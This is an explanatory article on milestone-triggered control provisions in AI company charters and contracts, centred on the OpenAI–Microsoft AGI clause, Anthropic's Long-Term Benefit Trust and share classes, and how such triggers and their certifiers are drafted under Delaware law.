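# Milestone-triggered control provisions in AI company charters and partnership contracts

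## What a milestone-triggered control provision is

A milestone-triggered control provision is a term in a company's charter or in a contract that moves a decision right from one party to another when a stated condition is met. The right may be the power to choose directors, or the freedom to build products on a partner's technology. The condition may be a sum of money raised, a date, a founder's departure or a level of technical capability. Venture capitalists have used such terms for decades, often to gain more control over young companies that miss their targets. Since 2019, AI companies have used them to settle in advance who will be in charge if the technology becomes very powerful or the business very large.

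Most of the evidence comes from two cases. The first is a contract OpenAI signed with Microsoft in 2019. Once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This "AGI clause" lasted in changing forms until April 2026, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects its successive wordings. The second is Anthropic, which in 2023 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the right to elect some of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the arrangement as outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would start with one director out of five and later elect three.

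A milestone-triggered control provision has four parts. The first is the trigger, the condition that must be met. The second is the certifier, the person or body with authority under the document to decide whether the condition has been met. The third is the right that changes hands. The fourth is the rule on who can change the terms, including any override, which is a vote or procedure that lets others cancel the right without its holder's consent.

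### An invented example

Suppose a trust elects two of a company's five directors and the shareholders elect the other three. Under the company's charter, the trust may elect a third director once the company has raised $1 billion. Reaching that milestone would let the trust elect three of the five directors, a majority of the board.

The trigger of $1 billion raised is ambiguous. The company has sold $920 million of shares and borrowed $150 million, so it has passed the threshold by $70 million if loans count as money raised, but is $80 million short if only share sales count. The wording also leaves unclear whether an investor's promise to pay another $200 million next year counts.

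It also does not name a certifier. If the board has to make the finding, the three directors the shareholders chose must vote to end their own majority, and they can avoid the vote by keeping the item off the agenda. An outside accountant has less reason to stall, but someone still has to hire the accountant and provide the financial records.

How much control the trust gains is also less clear than it looks. If the trust takes over an existing seat, it has three directors out of five. If the company adds a sixth seat, the trust has three out of six, and the board can deadlock. If the shareholders can enlarge the board to nine, they can make the trust's three seats a minority again. The trust's power to elect directors is also worth less if it can't remove them.

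It also matters who can change the threshold. If a bare majority of shareholders can amend it, they can do so in the week before the fundraising closes. But if any amendment needs the trust's agreement, a drafting mistake in the trust's favour may be permanent.

### Boards, shares and contracts

A corporation's board of directors appoints and oversees the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. Only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced the Trust. Anyone who can fill a majority of the board seats can therefore control a company while owning very little of it.

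Anthropic, like most large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows a corporation to issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, describes several classes of stock. Class T stock, which the Trust holds, carries the right to elect a majority of the board but no claim on profits. Class N stock, held mainly by business partners, has the same economic rights as the Class A shares offered to the public, but no votes except where the law requires them.

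A company sets out these classes in its certificate of incorporation, the charter it files with the state. The certificate may also require a larger vote than usual for some decisions, under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter. Delaware law lets the voting rights of a class depend on "facts ascertainable outside the certificate of incorporation", if the certificate clearly states how those facts operate. Such facts include "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation". A Delaware charter can therefore make voting rights depend on a milestone and name who certifies it, including the company itself. A Delaware court cited this language when it upheld a charter that made votes depend on who held the shares, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Court Upholds Identity-Based Voting Within Single Class of Stock*.

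Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary corporation may weigh the interests of other groups only where doing so serves the stockholders financially. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires PBC directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the certificate. PBC status changes what directors must consider but not who picks them, which Anthropic gave as its reason for adding the Trust.

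The OpenAI–Microsoft terms are contractual and cover a technology licence and a revenue share. A technology licence is permission to use another party's intellectual property, such as a model's trained weights or the code that runs it. It may be exclusive, it may expire, and it may cover only some of the owner's technology. The holder decides what to build with the technology while the licence lasts, so losing the licence counts as a shift of control. A revenue share is a percentage of one company's revenue that it pays to its partner. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. A revenue share transfers money rather than control, but for a time the two companies tied it to the same trigger as the licence.

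A provision in a certificate governs every stockholder, including those who buy in later, and the company can change it only by formal amendment. Under the Delaware Code, a class of stock votes separately on an amendment that would harm its rights. A provision in a contract binds only the signatories, who can change it whenever they all agree. Pereira (2023), in *The Law of Contingent Control in Venture Capital*, identifies two drawbacks of putting control terms in private shareholders' agreements: outsiders cannot see them, and courts may decline to enforce some.

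The word "charter" has more than one meaning here. Lawyers use it for the certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a published statement of principles, which creates no shares and gives nobody a vote. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) uses "charter" for the company's one-sentence public purpose, which does appear in its certificate. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter, so a phrase from a mission statement became a commercial term.

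### Why make control wait for an event

A company and its investor cannot foresee what they will later disagree about, and a contract that tried to cover every case would never be finished. Economists call contracts that leave some cases out incomplete. Pereira writes that the parties usually deal with this by agreeing in advance to give the right to decide in a given situation to whichever side is less likely to abuse it. This also spares them a later negotiation in which one side may have much more bargaining power. In the best-known model of the problem, by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, investors should have control in situations where pursuing value uncompromisingly is best for both sides together, and entrepreneurs should have it otherwise. This works only if the parties can describe those situations beforehand.

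Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts for 213 venture investments in 119 companies, made between the late 1980s and 1999. Nearly 73 percent made some right or payment depend on a later event, or about 53 percent excluding terms that depend only on a founder staying at the firm. Voting control could switch sides depending on later performance in 18 percent of all rounds and about a quarter of first rounds. The triggers were concrete. For example, one investor would get three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a threshold, and another would get a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. The 14 investment firms all had a relationship with the researchers and were probably better than average, so the numbers reflect skilled drafters more than typical ones.

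Control can also shift when a company succeeds. In 95 percent of these rounds, the investors' special shares would convert to common stock if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price they had paid. The investors then lost most of their extra powers. The AGI clause looks loosely similar, since the investor's special rights were to end when the company did extraordinarily well. The clause also helped OpenAI raise money. In 2019 the company needed a lot of capital for computing, and it proposed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft while keeping whatever came after. A partner who thinks AGI is decades away gives up little by accepting this limit, while a developer who thinks AGI is close keeps what it values most. Their opposite expectations make it easier to agree at first but are likely to cause trouble later.

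The Trust fits the venture pattern less well. In Aghion and Bolton's model, control passes between an investor and an entrepreneur, both of whom want the company to make money. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest, and their power was to grow with the company, on the theory that a larger AI company affects people outside it more. The venture evidence is therefore good evidence that lawyers can write a workable trigger, but much weaker evidence on whether a trigger can protect the public.

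### The provisions and the documents behind them

Outsiders can check some of these provisions against the full text and others hardly at all.

Anthropic's certificates have been the easiest to get, because Delaware keeps them on file. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, analyses copies that its author requested from the state, and Willison (2026) found a shared folder where Zach Stein-Perlman had posted versions dating back to 2021. The agreement that governs the Trust stayed private for much longer. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post from 7 October 2026, loops (2026) was still asking Anthropic to publish it.

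Less than three weeks later, on 26 October, Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among them, along with five charter and bylaw documents. The exhibits also include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. Anthropic blacked out many of the figures, including the revenue targets that govern part of Google's funding, so readers can see that a trigger exists but not where it is set. The filing also describes a special share that will give Anthropic's co-founders 50.1 percent of the general vote. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave, and that the Trust will run it after that.

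The record on OpenAI and Microsoft is less complete. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the companies' 36-page 2019 contract came out as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Before the trial, GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them newly released in the same case. The account of the profit test that supposedly defined AGI in the 2023 agreement comes from a report in The Information, based on papers OpenAI had given to investors.

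The public has only the companies' own summaries of the two latest rounds, each about a page of bullet points. OpenAI (2025) described the October 2025 agreement, under which an independent panel was to verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 the two companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but the passage that Willison quotes does not restate it. Microsoft's (2026) summary of the April 2026 amendment never mentions AGI. It describes OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", from which Willison inferred that the clause was dead. That is very probably right, but anyone drafting a similar term should know that they are relying on a summary.

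The table gives the provisions by date. For the last three rows, the date is that of the public filing.

| Date | Provision | Trigger | What changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI–Microsoft contract | OpenAI reaches AGI | Microsoft loses its commercial rights to the technology | Willison |
| 2021 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Committee, forerunner of the Trust | A date in 2023 | The committee elects its first director | Anthropic |
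| 2023 | OpenAI–Microsoft agreement, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | AGI counts as achieved | Willison |
| 2023 | Anthropic's Class T stock | Time passed or money raised | The Trust's directors go from one to two to three out of five | Morley and colleagues |
| October 2025 | OpenAI–Microsoft agreement | A panel verifies AGI | The revenue share ends, as do Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods if they have not already expired after 2030 | OpenAI |
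| April 2026 | OpenAI–Microsoft amendment | Fixed dates replace AGI | The licence runs through 2032; the revenue share runs through 2030, under a cap | Microsoft |
| October 2026 | Google's and Amazon's funding of Anthropic | Revenue targets (Google); computing capacity (Amazon) | More money becomes available | Rijo |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's employee voting stock | The holder joins a competitor | The holder loses the stock | Rijo |
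| October 2026 | Anthropic's founder share | Enough co-founders leave | The Trust runs the company | Mowshowitz |

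## Writing the trigger: capability, profit, money raised, date or departure

AI companies have made control depend on five kinds of event: a level of capability, a profit, a sum of money raised, a date and a person's departure. A drafter choosing between them needs to know how easily people will agree that the event has happened and how much either side can speed it up or delay it. The drafter also needs to know how closely the event matches the parties' concerns when they signed, though the triggers that match best tend to be the hardest to verify.

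| Trigger | Example | How clear it is | Who can hurry or delay it | Fit with the drafters' concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI reaches AGI | Poor | The developer, which chooses what to build, test and announce | Close |
| Profit | OpenAI's systems can generate about $100 billion | Good for profit already earned, poor for the ability to earn it | The company, through its spending | Close if the concern is repaying investors, loose if it is powerful AI |
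| Money raised | $6 billion, for Anthropic's Trust | Good, once the document deals with loans and promised money | The company, if it can do without the money | Loose, since size stands in for influence |
| Date | Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 | Very good | Nobody, without an amendment | Loose, since it rests on a guess about the pace of progress |
| Departure | Anthropic's co-founders leave | Good, if the document defines leaving | The person concerned, and anyone who can dismiss them | Close if the concern is who runs the company |

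A date is the easiest trigger to write. Neither side can move it alone, but both can plan around it, as when a partner whose licence is about to expire rushes out products in the last year. But a date has no connection to the technology, so it works only if the drafters guessed the pace of progress roughly right.

A funding threshold is nearly as clear. A company can delay reaching it by borrowing or by selling fewer shares, but the delay would be expensive for an AI company that needs billions for computing, so the threshold is hard to avoid for long. It is only a rough measure of what Anthropic's drafters cared about, because a company can raise a great deal of money and still build mediocre models.

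### What "AGI" left undefined

OpenAI's Charter, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) dates to 9 April 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract with Microsoft, as techyes quotes it, uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system". The change may be only grammatical, but a company with one excellent model for coding, another for customer service and a third for legal research might satisfy the Charter's wording but not the contract's.

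Neither wording specifies which humans to compare the system with. They could be average workers, leading specialists, or people who use AI tools. The last possibility matters more as the tools spread. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort from agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If the comparison is with a researcher who has three agents, a new system has to outperform that researcher and earlier AI systems working together.

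The word "most" also causes trouble. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, an early-2026 commentary, first quotes the definition correctly but later paraphrases it as outperforming "most humans", although "most" in the original refers to the work. The drafters also did not settle whether to count jobs, tasks, hours or wages, or whether to include physical labour. If physical work earns 40 percent of all wages and no AI system can do it, a system would have to outperform people at more than 83 percent of the remaining work (50 out of 60) to pass half of all work by value. If only desk work counts, the system would have to outperform them at just over half of the desk work.

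The work against which AI is measured also changes. When software takes over a task, the price of that task usually falls, and the remaining work is increasingly what people still do better. OpenAI expects this within its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. AI might never meet a test that counts only the work employers still pay people to do. A drafter could avoid this by fixing the list of occupations as of the signing date, though the list would become outdated.

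"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and "highly autonomous" has no numerical threshold. Reuters adds that a system's performance at real work may be impossible to measure before deployment, and that law or ethics may slow deployment for reasons unrelated to capability.

OpenAI has also described AGI in other ways. When it announced the Microsoft deal, OpenAI (2019) wrote of a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. Such a system might be a superb scientist and still be unable to do most jobs. A later OpenAI web page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In April 2026 the company published new principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), concentrate less on the future and more on the present. The 2019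 contract contained its own definition, so later changes in OpenAI's public statements did not alter it. Copying a phrase from a mission statement into a contract protects the contract from such changes in the same way.

The 2019 announcement instead defined what Microsoft would get, offering it "pre-AGI technologies". "Pre-AGI" could mean either made before AGI or less capable than AGI. On the first reading, Microsoft keeps whatever OpenAI built before AGI arrived, including the methods that led to it. On the second, a simple speech-recognition model that OpenAI released after AGI arrived would still be pre-AGI, and Microsoft could still sell it. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, describes something close to the first reading, in which Microsoft could go on using existing models but risked losing later ones. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's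 founders, also told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had the option, but no obligation, to license any given technology. If the contract matched that description, OpenAI could withhold a technology it considered close to AGI without having to prove that it was AGI.

### The $100 billion test

By 2023 the two companies had reportedly added a profit figure to their definition of AGI. The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that AGI would count as achieved "only when" OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. There was a maximum because OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time.

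The figure seems to have come from finance more than from computer science. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 targeted a $92 billion return on investments of about $13 billion, or roughly seven times the money invested. Since Microsoft was by far the largest backer, the test probably measured when it would have earned the return it wanted. That is a reasonable aim for an investor, but it makes "AGI" a misleading name for the condition. In 2018 OpenAI had warned prospective investors, in a term sheet among the exhibits The Verge lists, that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", yet five years later the test for AGI was a profit figure.

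Despite its specific figure, a trigger based on the "ability" to generate $100 billion in profit depends mostly on what "ability" means. A company's accounts show the profit it has earned, but the profit its systems could earn is a forecast that requires assumptions about price, number of customers and number of years. Without a time limit, any steadily profitable product can eventually generate $100 billion.

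It is also unclear whether the model's profit or the company's counts. A model might bring in more than it costs to run while the company loses money training the next one. Even a test of actual earnings would leave the company some control over the timing, since it can spend the money before it becomes profit. The 2018 term sheet left OpenAI free to reinvest all of its cash flow in research and development. OpenAI had little reason to delay, though, because reaching the milestone would free it from Microsoft.

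Accounts also differ on how the profit test related to the capability test. The Information's "only when" suggests that the profit condition was necessary, but perhaps not enough on its own. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and generate the returns. Ticong describes two alternatives, a declaration of AGI or a profitability threshold. If both conditions are required, Microsoft keeps its rights until its investment has paid off, however capable the models become. OpenAI has two ways to end those rights if either condition is enough.

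On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, it published a joint statement with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2026). The companies said the definition of AGI was unchanged but did not give it, and referred readers to the terms they had shared in October 2025, which were also a summary. The public therefore does not know whether the definition in force that February was the 2019 wording, the profit test or some combination. The profit test may also have become unusable by then. It was pegged to investors' maximum entitlement, and that entitlement may no longer have had a maximum after the October 2025 restructuring, which left Microsoft with 27 percent of a public benefit corporation.

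### Three tests applied to OpenAI in December 2026

The two companies have since replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. The Charter's definition, the profit test and a date can be compared as triggers for a contract signed today by applying each to OpenAI as it stands.

The best public evidence on the Charter's definition concerns one occupation, AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few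 days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI would struggle to show from these results that its systems are highly autonomous or that they outperform its own researchers. But AI research is unusually hard, so a system that fails at much of it might still outperform people at a good deal of ordinary office work. The success rates are also not fully reliable. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Researchers presumably also give agents tasks they expect the agents to complete. The Charter's test has probably not been met, but these results do not prove that.

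The result of the profit test depends on whether it requires actual earnings. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, after a loss of $10.1 billion in the second. If the test does require earnings, OpenAI has made no progress towards $100 billion and has lost $21 billion in six months. According to The Decoder's older report, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

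If the ability to earn is enough, OpenAI has a respectable argument that it has already passed the test. At the end of September, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. If it kept 20 percent of that as profit, it would earn $10 billion a year and reach $100 billion in ten years. At 40 percent, it would take five. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which makes little sense unless investors expect lifetime profits well above $100 billion. Microsoft's lawyers would reply that investors are paying for systems OpenAI has not built yet, and that the test covers only those it has developed. They would also question whether OpenAI could achieve a 20 percent margin, since its adjusted operating margin is minus 109 percent.

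The date test is quick to apply. The revenue share ends in 2030 and the licence in 2032, and both dates are indisputably years away.

So on most readings none of the three milestones has been reached, and the only serious argument is over the word "ability". The tests will give more clearly different results over the next few years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, and the same system can also do most other work better than people, the system will meet the Charter's test while the company may still be losing money. A licence ending on a fixed date would leave Microsoft with the technology for almost five more years.

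OpenAI could also meet the profit test but fail the Charter's, for example by earning $100 billion from a popular assistant that still needs constant supervision. If progress stalled and the losses continued, OpenAI would meet neither test, but Microsoft would still lose its licence on the set date.

### For and against a vague trigger

The best argument for vague wording is that nobody in 2019 could have written a good technical test for a system that did not yet exist. A drafter who tried would probably have chosen a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Reuters notes that leading AI systems have since scored above the human average in visual reasoning, English-language understanding and competition-level mathematics. Few people think those results mean AGI has arrived, so a benchmark trigger might have ended Microsoft's rights years too early.

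A fixed test also gives whoever gains from passing it a reason to train for it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar complaint in 2025 when he dismissed AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking". Measurable stand-ins such as computing power, which the October 2025 agreement used for a separate limit on Microsoft, are harder to dispute, but they also may not track capability, because better methods can produce a more capable system with less computing. A broad phrase such as the Charter's lets someone judge the actual technology.

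Vagueness helps people to sign, too. A precise definition would have forced the two sides to discover in 2019 how much they disagreed.

OpenAI and Microsoft disagree about what counts as AGI, and each side's reading tends to suit its interests. In late 2025, Altman casually remarked on a podcast that "we built AGI", adding that people hadn't really noticed. Nadella preferred to measure it by 10 percent growth in the world economy. OpenAI had already reached the milestone by Altman's standard but may never reach it by Nadella's. Altman's remark was not a formal declaration, but the two men ran the companies that had signed the contract, and a definition that permits both views does little to settle whether the milestone has been reached.

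Under the October 2025 terms, verification of AGI would have ended OpenAI's 20 percent revenue share. If that percentage applies to all revenue, the share comes to about $10 billion a year on annual revenue of $50 billion. With that much money at stake, the side that wants the change can gain leverage by threatening to claim AGI, even if the claim is weak, because the other side has to account for the chance that it succeeds.

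Outsiders can also argue over whether a trigger has been met, more easily when it depends on a public and much-disputed word like "AGI" than when it is a date. In 2024 Elon Musk, who was not a party to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, asked a court to determine whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, might qualify as AGI. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that this could affect the Microsoft partnership. In a later filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4 as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", and so presumably short of it.

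Other industries have moved away from wording like this. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which pass an insurer's losses from a disaster on to investors. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bonds covered. Issuers have since turned to triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies often make part of the price depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. Drafters in those industries could rely on existing weather stations and drug regulators, but nobody has an instrument that measures AGI.

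The case against vague triggers is stronger in a commercial contract between two companies with opposite interests, because they will soon bargain over anything left to judgment. Altman seems to have reached a similar view. He told CNBC in early 2026 that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when it arrives, although part of Amazon's investment reportedly could depend on AGI or a stock-market listing. Vagueness is easier to defend when the trigger is meant to protect the public, since a profit figure or a date reveals little about whether a system is dangerous, but someone without a stake in the answer must then apply the wording.

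A capability trigger may come too late for that purpose anyway, because a company may make its most important decisions just before it builds AGI. OpenAI's Charter addresses this with a forecast. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and suggested as a typical condition "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The forecast leaves time to act, but people can dispute the probability as well as the definition of AGI.

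Adding a date to a capability trigger reduces what is at stake in a dispute over whether the capability has been reached. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Verification at the start of 2027 would have ended Microsoft's access four years early, while verification in the middle of 2030 would have ended it six months early. If the parties never agreed about AGI, the rights would still have ended after 2030. Both sides therefore have to accept the date as an end to the rights even if they never agree that the capability has been reached.

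## Choosing who certifies that the milestone has been reached

Unlike a date, a milestone such as AGI requires someone to judge whether it has been reached. A drafter can give that decision to the party that gains from the milestone, the party that loses from it, both jointly, an outside panel or a court. OpenAI and Microsoft have tried several of these options. OpenAI's board had the power to decide in 2019, Microsoft reportedly got a say over one test in 2023, and the companies added an outside panel in October 2025.

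If a contract doesn't name anyone to certify the milestone and the parties disagree about whether it has been reached, a court will have to decide. Judges are independent, can order both sides to hand over documents, and give reasons that a higher court can review. But litigation is slow, few judges know much about AI, and a trial might expose the developer's research to competitors. A drafter who worries about these problems will name someone else and keep the court as a fallback.

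### The parties as certifiers

The party that gains from a milestone often knows the most about whether it has been reached. An AI developer can test its systems months before outsiders see them, and it can decide quickly without showing its research to anyone. The drawback is that the developer benefits from certifying that the milestone has been reached.

Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which relays reporting by The Information. The board ran a nonprofit, so its directors answered to a public mission and not to investors. The Decoder says the clause was originally meant to keep world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company, and the directors were a sensible choice if that was the aim. But they also oversaw the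 business that a finding of AGI would free from Microsoft, and anyone who can replace the directors can change the certifier.

Delaware courts will let a company's own board judge a dispute, but they won't always treat its answer as final. In the leading case, *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (Traynor, 2023), the state's Supreme Court reviewed a decision that a company had made in its own favour. Jason Terrell, a former director, held three grants of options totalling about 1.5 million Kiromic shares. The company argued that the agreement for the third grant had cancelled the first two, which would have left him with options on 14,285 shares after two stock splits. That agreement sent disputes about its interpretation to a committee under the board's control and made the committee's decision "final and binding". The committee sided with the company without giving reasons, and a lower court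 dismissed Terrell's lawsuit.

Traynor held that the lower court was right to let the committee decide first but wrong to dismiss the case without meaningful review of the committee's legal conclusions. On remand, the Delaware Court of Chancery noted in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (2024) that the Supreme Court had compared such committees to administrative tribunals, whose legal rulings federal judges review afresh. If Delaware law applied to the AGI clause, a court would probably defer to OpenAI's board on what a system could do, but much less on what "most economically valuable work" means.

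The party that loses out when the milestone is reached has the opposite incentive, to deny that it has been. Its agreement is therefore very convincing, but it may never agree. Microsoft had little reason to concede that OpenAI had reached AGI, and it would have struggled to judge whether it had. The Decoder reports that OpenAI shared information selectively, which made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps. A certifier with a stake in the outcome is less of a problem when auditors can check the facts. For example, they can check the amount of funds raised, which Anthropic's board certifies to trigger the Trust's right to more board seats.

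Requiring both parties to agree that the milestone has been reached protects each from a surprise declaration by the other. This works well for a milestone that both want to reach, such as one that releases more funding for a joint project. If reaching the milestone would hurt one side, joint certification gives that side a veto.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted a partial version of this in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. The Decoder, again relaying The Information, reports that OpenAI's board would also decide whether the company had met the profit test, known as "sufficient AGI", but that Microsoft had to approve the methodology. On this account, Microsoft had to agree on how to calculate the result, but not that OpenAI had passed the test.

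Microsoft's power to approve the forecasting method could come close to a veto. If OpenAI expects a profit of $10 billion a year, a ten-year forecast reaches the required $100 billion, but a five-year forecast reaches only $50 billion. Microsoft could make OpenAI fail the test by approving only the five-year forecast, without disputing any facts about the technology. The strength of this power also depends on whether Microsoft could refuse every method or had to act reasonably, which press accounts don't make clear.

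It is also unclear whether the board kept its sole power under the 2019 definition. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* describes the trigger before October 2025 as one that OpenAI alone could activate. That is consistent with the "sufficient AGI" report if OpenAI could choose which of the two tests to use. If it had to pass both, it needed Microsoft to approve the method before making any declaration.

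### The expert panel of October 2025

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. This protected Microsoft against a false or premature claim, but it didn't cover the case where OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it, since apparently only OpenAI could take the question to the panel. That gap is tolerable in a contract where the developer gains by declaring AGI, but it would be serious in a provision meant to protect the public, because the developer could avoid triggering the provision by not making a declaration.

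The companies' summary also did not specify whether a valid declaration had to come from the board, the chief executive or someone else. It tied different terms to different events. The revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI, while Microsoft faced limits on the computing power it could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology "prior to AGI being declared". If OpenAI declared AGI in January and the panel verified it in June, Microsoft might have been free of the limits for five months while still collecting its revenue share. The full contract may deal with this, but a drafter can avoid the problem by tying all the terms to the same event.

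The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI would appoint the panel, but OpenAI's announcement contains no rule on appointments. The companies also never disclosed several details that could each have decided a dispute: the panel's size, standard of proof, access to OpenAI's models, deadline, and any right of appeal.

Suppose OpenAI declares AGI on 1 January 2027 because it has a system that does most office work well but no physical work, and Microsoft disagrees. The revenue share is worth $10 billion a year and continues until the panel verifies the claim. If Microsoft has to approve every panel member, it can reject candidates for six months and collect about $5 billion in the meantime. If OpenAI picks the whole panel, Microsoft has little more protection than it had in 2019.

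If the companies eventually agree on five members and three of them accept OpenAI's claim, the payments end under a majority rule but continue under a unanimity rule. If there are four members and they split two-two, the payments continue unless someone has a casting vote. The standard of proof matters just as much. The three members in favour might each see a 60 percent chance that the system meets the definition. That is enough if they have to find it more likely than not, the usual standard in American civil cases, but probably too little if they need "clear and convincing" evidence.

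The panel members' confidence will also depend on what OpenAI lets them see. OpenAI might report that its system beats human workers at 70 percent of office tasks. Panel members who can run the system themselves, on tasks OpenAI did not choose, might find that it wins at only 40 percent.

Without a deadline, a cautious panel might spend a year watching the system at work in ordinary companies, which would cost OpenAI another $10 billion. If the contract treated 90 days without a decision as approval, Microsoft would lose most of that money instead.

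If the panel verified AGI after counting only office work, Microsoft could object that the definition includes physical work. The objection would have no effect if the panel's decision were final. If a court could review how the panel read the contract, Microsoft might get the decision reversed, and the two companies would need a rule on who holds the disputed payments until the court ruled. If the panel instead rejected the claim, OpenAI would want to know whether it could declare AGI again a month later with a slightly better model.

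The companies probably never formed the panel, though they may have discussed names in private. They announced no members, and in their joint statement of February 2026, which Willison quotes, they confirmed only that the process for determining AGI "remains the same". About six months after they announced the panel, the April amendment made the revenue share independent of technological progress. The panel cannot have verified AGI before then, because that would have ended the revenue share, which was still running when the companies signed the amendment.

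### Expert determination and arbitration

Delaware law distinguishes two jobs a contract can give an outside certifier. In an expert determination, a specialist settles a narrow factual question, such as what a property is worth. In an arbitration, a private judge settles the whole dispute, including what the contract means and who owes what. The table gives the usual position for each, drawn from Delaware decisions, but the parties can change much of it in their contract.

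| | Expert determination | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| What the certifier decides | A specific question of fact within its expertise | All the factual and legal issues needed to resolve the dispute |
| Procedure | Informal | Rules that let each side present its case |
| Who decides what evidence counts | A court, by reading the contract | The arbitrator |
| Court review | Findings of fact bind the parties; a court reviews legal conclusions | Very narrow, even if the arbitrator makes a legal mistake |

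Millions of dollars can depend on the distinction, as they did in *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (Laster, 2018). Informa had bought Penton's business for about $1.56 billion under a contract that divided certain tax benefits between buyer and seller. Informa assigned $40 million of deductions to the period before the sale, which entitled the seller to a refund of about $600,000. If Informa had assigned them to the period after the sale, the seller would have received roughly $16 million.

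The contract sent such disputes to the accounting firm Ernst & Young, acting as "an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". The seller wanted to show the accountants earlier drafts of the deal. Laster held that an expert, unlike an arbitrator, could not decide whether to consider them. The court therefore had to interpret the contract itself, and it found that the contract excluded the drafts.

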